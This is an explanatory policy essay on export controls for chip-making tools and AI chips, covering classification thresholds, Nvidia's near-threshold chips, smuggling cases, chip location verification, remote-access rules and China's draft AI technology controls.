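ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and each one ships in about 40 freight containers, so Dutch officials could know where every machine is. Horkos got hundreds of machine tools past the authorities, but no company could do that with EUV machines. A buyer also cannot run one without months of help from the seller, so a false end-use statement would achieve little. If the Netherlands refuses an export licence, there is no Japanese or South Korean competitor to take the order.

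None of this holds for five-axis mills. Many countries make them, thousands of workshops can run them, and a dealer can move one by lorry. Owners can run them for years without the maker's help. Deposition and etching tools fall between the two cases. They need more service than mills, but they have several foreign suppliers and increasingly good Chinese ones. Experience with machine tools is therefore a better guide to them than experience with EUV.

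Customers for advanced chip tools are also much easier to find. A modern fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and is visible from the air, whereas a workshop that makes missile parts can look like any other workshop. How a fab uses its tools is harder to see. A company can buy an immersion machine to make car chips and later use it to make advanced processors without moving it or changing anything visible to a customs officer or a satellite, so an inspector would have to examine the wafers to detect the switch.

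## Applying the method to AI chips and computing power

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Data centres link thousands of these chips.

Much of the machine-tool method also applies to AI chips. Officials can list chips by performance, demand end-use statements and refuse licences, and chip supply is at least as concentrated as controller supply. The military link is indirect, as it is for machine tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that models trained on these chips could help design weapons, support cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

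The main difference is quantity. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight mills, while Nvidia sells millions of chips a year. Chips are also easier to move and install. A large mill weighs many tonnes and needs its maker's help to install, but a few people can carry a server with eight AI chips, and any competent data-centre technician can set it up. A licensing mistake does less lasting damage with chips, because an AI chip is usually outdated within about five years, whereas a mill exported by mistake can cut blades for decades.

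### How the limits work

The American list covers AI chips in entry 3A090, which relies on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers multiplied.

A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

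| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside both parts unless its TPP reaches 4,800. The bureau rewrote much of the surrounding law in November 2026, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions no changes to these limits.

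Take an invented data-centre chip whose datasheet gives 1,050 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, 500 trillion at 8 bits and 250 trillion at 16 bits. The brochure also advertises 2,100 trillion at 4 bits for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. An officer would classify it as follows:

1. Ignore the sparse figure, because the rule uses the value for ordinary, dense calculations.
2. Multiply each remaining figure by its bit length. This gives 4,200, 4,000 and 4,000.
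3. Take the highest result. The TPP is 4,200, which is under 4,800.
4. Divide by the logic area. If that is 700 mm², the performance density is 6.0.
5. Compare both numbers with the table. The chip is in 3A090.a because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92.

If the designer spread the same circuits over 750 mm², the density would fall to 5.6 and the chip would move to 3A090.b. At this performance, the chip would need more than 2,625 mm² of logic to leave the entry altogether, about three times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The designer could also sell the chip as a gaming card, but only if it really was a gaming card.

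The rule uses theoretical peak performance and assumes the highest figure the maker advertises. Using this figure is much easier than measuring a milling machine, which requires keeping a room at a steady temperature for 12 hours.

A dishonest designer could still understate a chip's performance to the factory that makes it. The rule therefore requires contract chipmakers to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14 nm process or better is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. A designer that the bureau has approved can overcome this presumption by vouching for the chip's performance figures. Otherwise, the chipmaker or an approved packaging firm usually does so by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. They can estimate the number from the chip's area. At 130 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit would be about 230 mm². The November rule narrowed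 these options for designers based in countries where the chips require a licence.

### Chips that stop just short of a limit

The first American limits, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of its best chips but had slower connections. The October 2023 rule, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) describes as refining the scope of the first, dropped the connection test and added one for performance density.

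Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the threshold of 2,400, and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. It was therefore outside the entry, just as a mill with a stated accuracy of 6.1 µm is outside the nuclear suppliers' list.

A buyer can partly make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Reaching a combined TPP of 12 million would take about 5,100 H20s, or about 760 of Nvidia's faster H200s. The H20s would need more space, electricity and wiring, and would do some jobs less efficiently, but they could do much of the same work. Two mills that each miss by 20 µm, however, cannot make a part accurate to 5 µm. A chip just below the limit is therefore a bigger loophole than a machine tool just below one. The density test is a sensible response because it makes buying many weak chips expensive.

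The limits also do not cover how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a lot when the chip runs a finished model. The H20 could read its memory faster than some more restricted chips. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, even though the entry did not cover it. The government began granting licences a few months later.

### American policy on sales to China

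Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials previously presumed they would refuse these exports. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published figures give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so the TPP limit seems to have been chosen to fit that chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limit.

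An exporter must meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a new model designed for China does not qualify.
- Total shipments to China and Macau stay within 50% of the amount shipped to American customers.
- The sales do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The Chinese customer screens its own users and prevents unauthorised remote access.
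- An independent laboratory in the United States tests every shipment.

The laboratory may test a sample, but it chooses the sample itself. This avoids the weakness in the rule on stated accuracy for machine tools, which let the builder report its five worst machines. The laboratory must also have no financial interest in the sale.

The more generous policy does not cover Chinese companies abroad, and officials still refuse licences for sales to them by default. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the bureau confirmed on 31 May that sales to any company with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever that company is based. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a loophole.

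Congress may tighten the policy through the same defence bill that contains the MATCH Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.

Finland has put high-performance chips such as GPUs on its national control list, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). Other EU members can choose whether to require licences for the same items.

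### The evidence on smuggling

Chips restricted by these rules have reached China illegally. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling charges in October 2025, and the Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators in the wider case seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

Larger cases are still unproven. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reviews this and other cases. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of the servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The estimate is reasonable, because if a server with eight chips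 costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, the order comes to about 8,300 servers and 83 megawatts before cooling. The comparison shows that the servers were unlikely to be running in Thailand, but it doesn't show where they went.

The most disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but has not said how many were in each place. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In Singapore, the head of another Nvidia partner, Aperia, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

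| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed | Import figures compared with chips found in an audit | Nvidia says it later found nearly all of them |
| 240,000 chips, worth $7.5 billion | Accounts from two people who know a Megaspeed executive | Second-hand, and may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases |
| 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000 | Indirect evidence, in a 2025 study that Grunewald co-wrote | A very wide range |
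| Almost half of China's AI computing power | Grunewald's 2026 estimate | Combines smuggled chips with rented ones, most of them probably legal |

The second figure works out to about $31,000 a chip, close to the $34,000 implied by Megaspeed's reported purchases, so the numbers are at least plausible, though neither price shows where the chips ended up. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Washington allowed those sales in December 2025. Smuggling was probably a larger source than licensed sales in some years, but nobody can say by how much.

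Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of diversion. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) goes further than the testimony it quotes. According to the House committee's account, Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. He changed his position, but did not admit that Nvidia sold the chips illegally.

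In these cases, as with the Columbus machine tools, the order was often too large for the buyer's known business, which an exporter could have noticed before shipping.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals. The bill was in the defence bill's text in December but was not yet law.

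In the most demanding option, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most about 100 × *t* km away. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds is therefore within about 500 km of it and cannot be in China.

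A slow reply proves very little, because a congested network can also cause delay. The check becomes harder near a border. For a data centre in northern Vietnam, 150 km from China, the server would have to be nearby and the reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

| | Relocation detector in a machine tool | Location signal from a chip |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | A sensor trips when someone moves the machine | A server times the chip's signed reply |
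| Who checks | The builder, before it issues a restart code | The chipmaker, or another operator of the servers |
| What it can prove | That the machine moved, or shook badly | That the chip was within a certain distance at that moment |
| What happens if the check fails | The machine stops | Nothing automatic, unless the maker adds a lock |
| What it misses | A new use at the same site | A new use, or a user in another country |

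Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. That suggests the basic method works, but customers who buy from smugglers are the least likely to install it.

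The objections on security and trust are more serious than those on feasibility. The method depends on nobody extracting a chip's secret key, and adding any feature that can communicate with an outside server gives attackers another target. A company may also not want Nvidia or the US government to know how many chips it runs and where. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible security risks in the H20. Nvidia said its chips contained no back doors, but a foreign buyer cannot easily verify this. An independent operator, published software, and a signal that reveals only distance, not what the chip is doing, would help.

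Inspections would avoid some of these problems. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for a visit. The Megaspeed audit supports this criticism. If most of the missing chips turned up only on later visits to other warehouses, an inspector would need to be sure nobody had moved chips between sites to be counted twice. Checking serial numbers at every site on the same day would largely solve this.

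### Renting computing power across a border

A weapons plant that uses a milling machine in Malaysia has to ship the finished parts home, and customs officers might find them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can send its data and download the trained model over the internet, so no hardware crosses a border after the chips arrive. The machine-tool rules on software sent electronically offer only limited guidance here, because the customer does not receive a copy of anything controlled.

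Until recently this was generally legal, according to Grunewald, if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The bureau closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim was to align remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.)

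The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant amount as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The threshold applies across data centres that work together as one, so an operator cannot stay below it simply by dividing a customer's work between two linked buildings.

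A later change of use can also require a licence. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and then rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt because the bureau considers them less dangerous.

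The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The requirement is similar to the EU's ban on some exports to Kyrgyzstan, but exporters can still apply for a licence, which makes more sense for countries with large data-centre industries.

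Enforcement will depend heavily on data-centre operators. They have to find out who owns a customer, whether it is renting for someone else, and how much capacity it uses across sites. Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as "significant but contestable", so operators may challenge them.

The rule still works by controlling exports and transfers of hardware. It does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. The American list also no longer has an entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created one, but officials never enforced that rule and removed the entry in November.

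Renting out chips can give a supplier more control than selling them. A cloud company can see how much capacity a customer uses and cut the customer off within minutes, whereas refusing to service a machine tool may take years to have an effect. Licensed rental to a known customer could therefore be safer than selling the same chips. But cutting off access cannot undo training that has already finished, and a cloud company that inspects its customers' work closely enough to detect military use will lose some of them.

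### China's draft controls on AI technology

China makes its own distinction between transferring technology and letting foreigners use it. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the ministry was adding 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export. The 40 items presumably include the 23 AI technologies.

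AsiaOne reported that month that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install such a model on a foreign customer's servers, but could answer the same customer's questions from servers in China. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

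This resembles the Bucy task force's distinction between products and the means of making them. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model gets only the answers, while one who has a copy can study it, adapt it and keep using it after relations break down. China's draft therefore restricts the transfer that would most help a competitor, but lets its companies sell the service. The American rule on chips also restricts renting out computing power, because a customer who rents enough of it can build a model and keep it.

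### Whether to control chips as well as the tools that make them

Even if China cannot buy the best chip-making tools, the chips themselves also need controls, because Chinese companies can import what Chinese fabs cannot make. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese fabs produce a million AI chips a year, each a third as powerful as an H200. Importing 500,000 H200s would more than double the country's new supply of computing power. Chip sales could therefore cancel much of the effect of refusing to sell China EUV machines. Chip controls also work sooner, since a data centre needs new chips every few years while a fab can use its existing tools for decades.

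An AI chip is also a production tool. It can be used to train many models, including ones that write software or help design new chips. The task force's relaxed attitude to finished products is therefore a poor guide for AI chips.

Critics argue that chip controls are costly and push buyers toward other suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the worldwide rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer goods and servers already in use. That criticism was fair for a rule that set quotas for most countries, but it applies much less to limits aimed mainly at China and diversion. Nvidia has a stronger argument, which is that Chinese developers who can't buy its chips will learn to use Huawei's chips and software. Each sale Nvidia loses can help fund a competitor, as may have happened with Chinese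 machine tools.

That argument is weaker for chips while controls on chipmaking tools hold, because refusing to sell chips does less to build up a rival. A Chinese machine-tool builder that gains a customer can usually expand its factory, but Huawei needs advanced fabs to make more chips, and those fabs lack EUV machines. If Chinese fabs learn to make comparable chips in large numbers, Nvidia will lose customers under the limits on chip exports without China losing much computing power, and the limits should rise or lapse.
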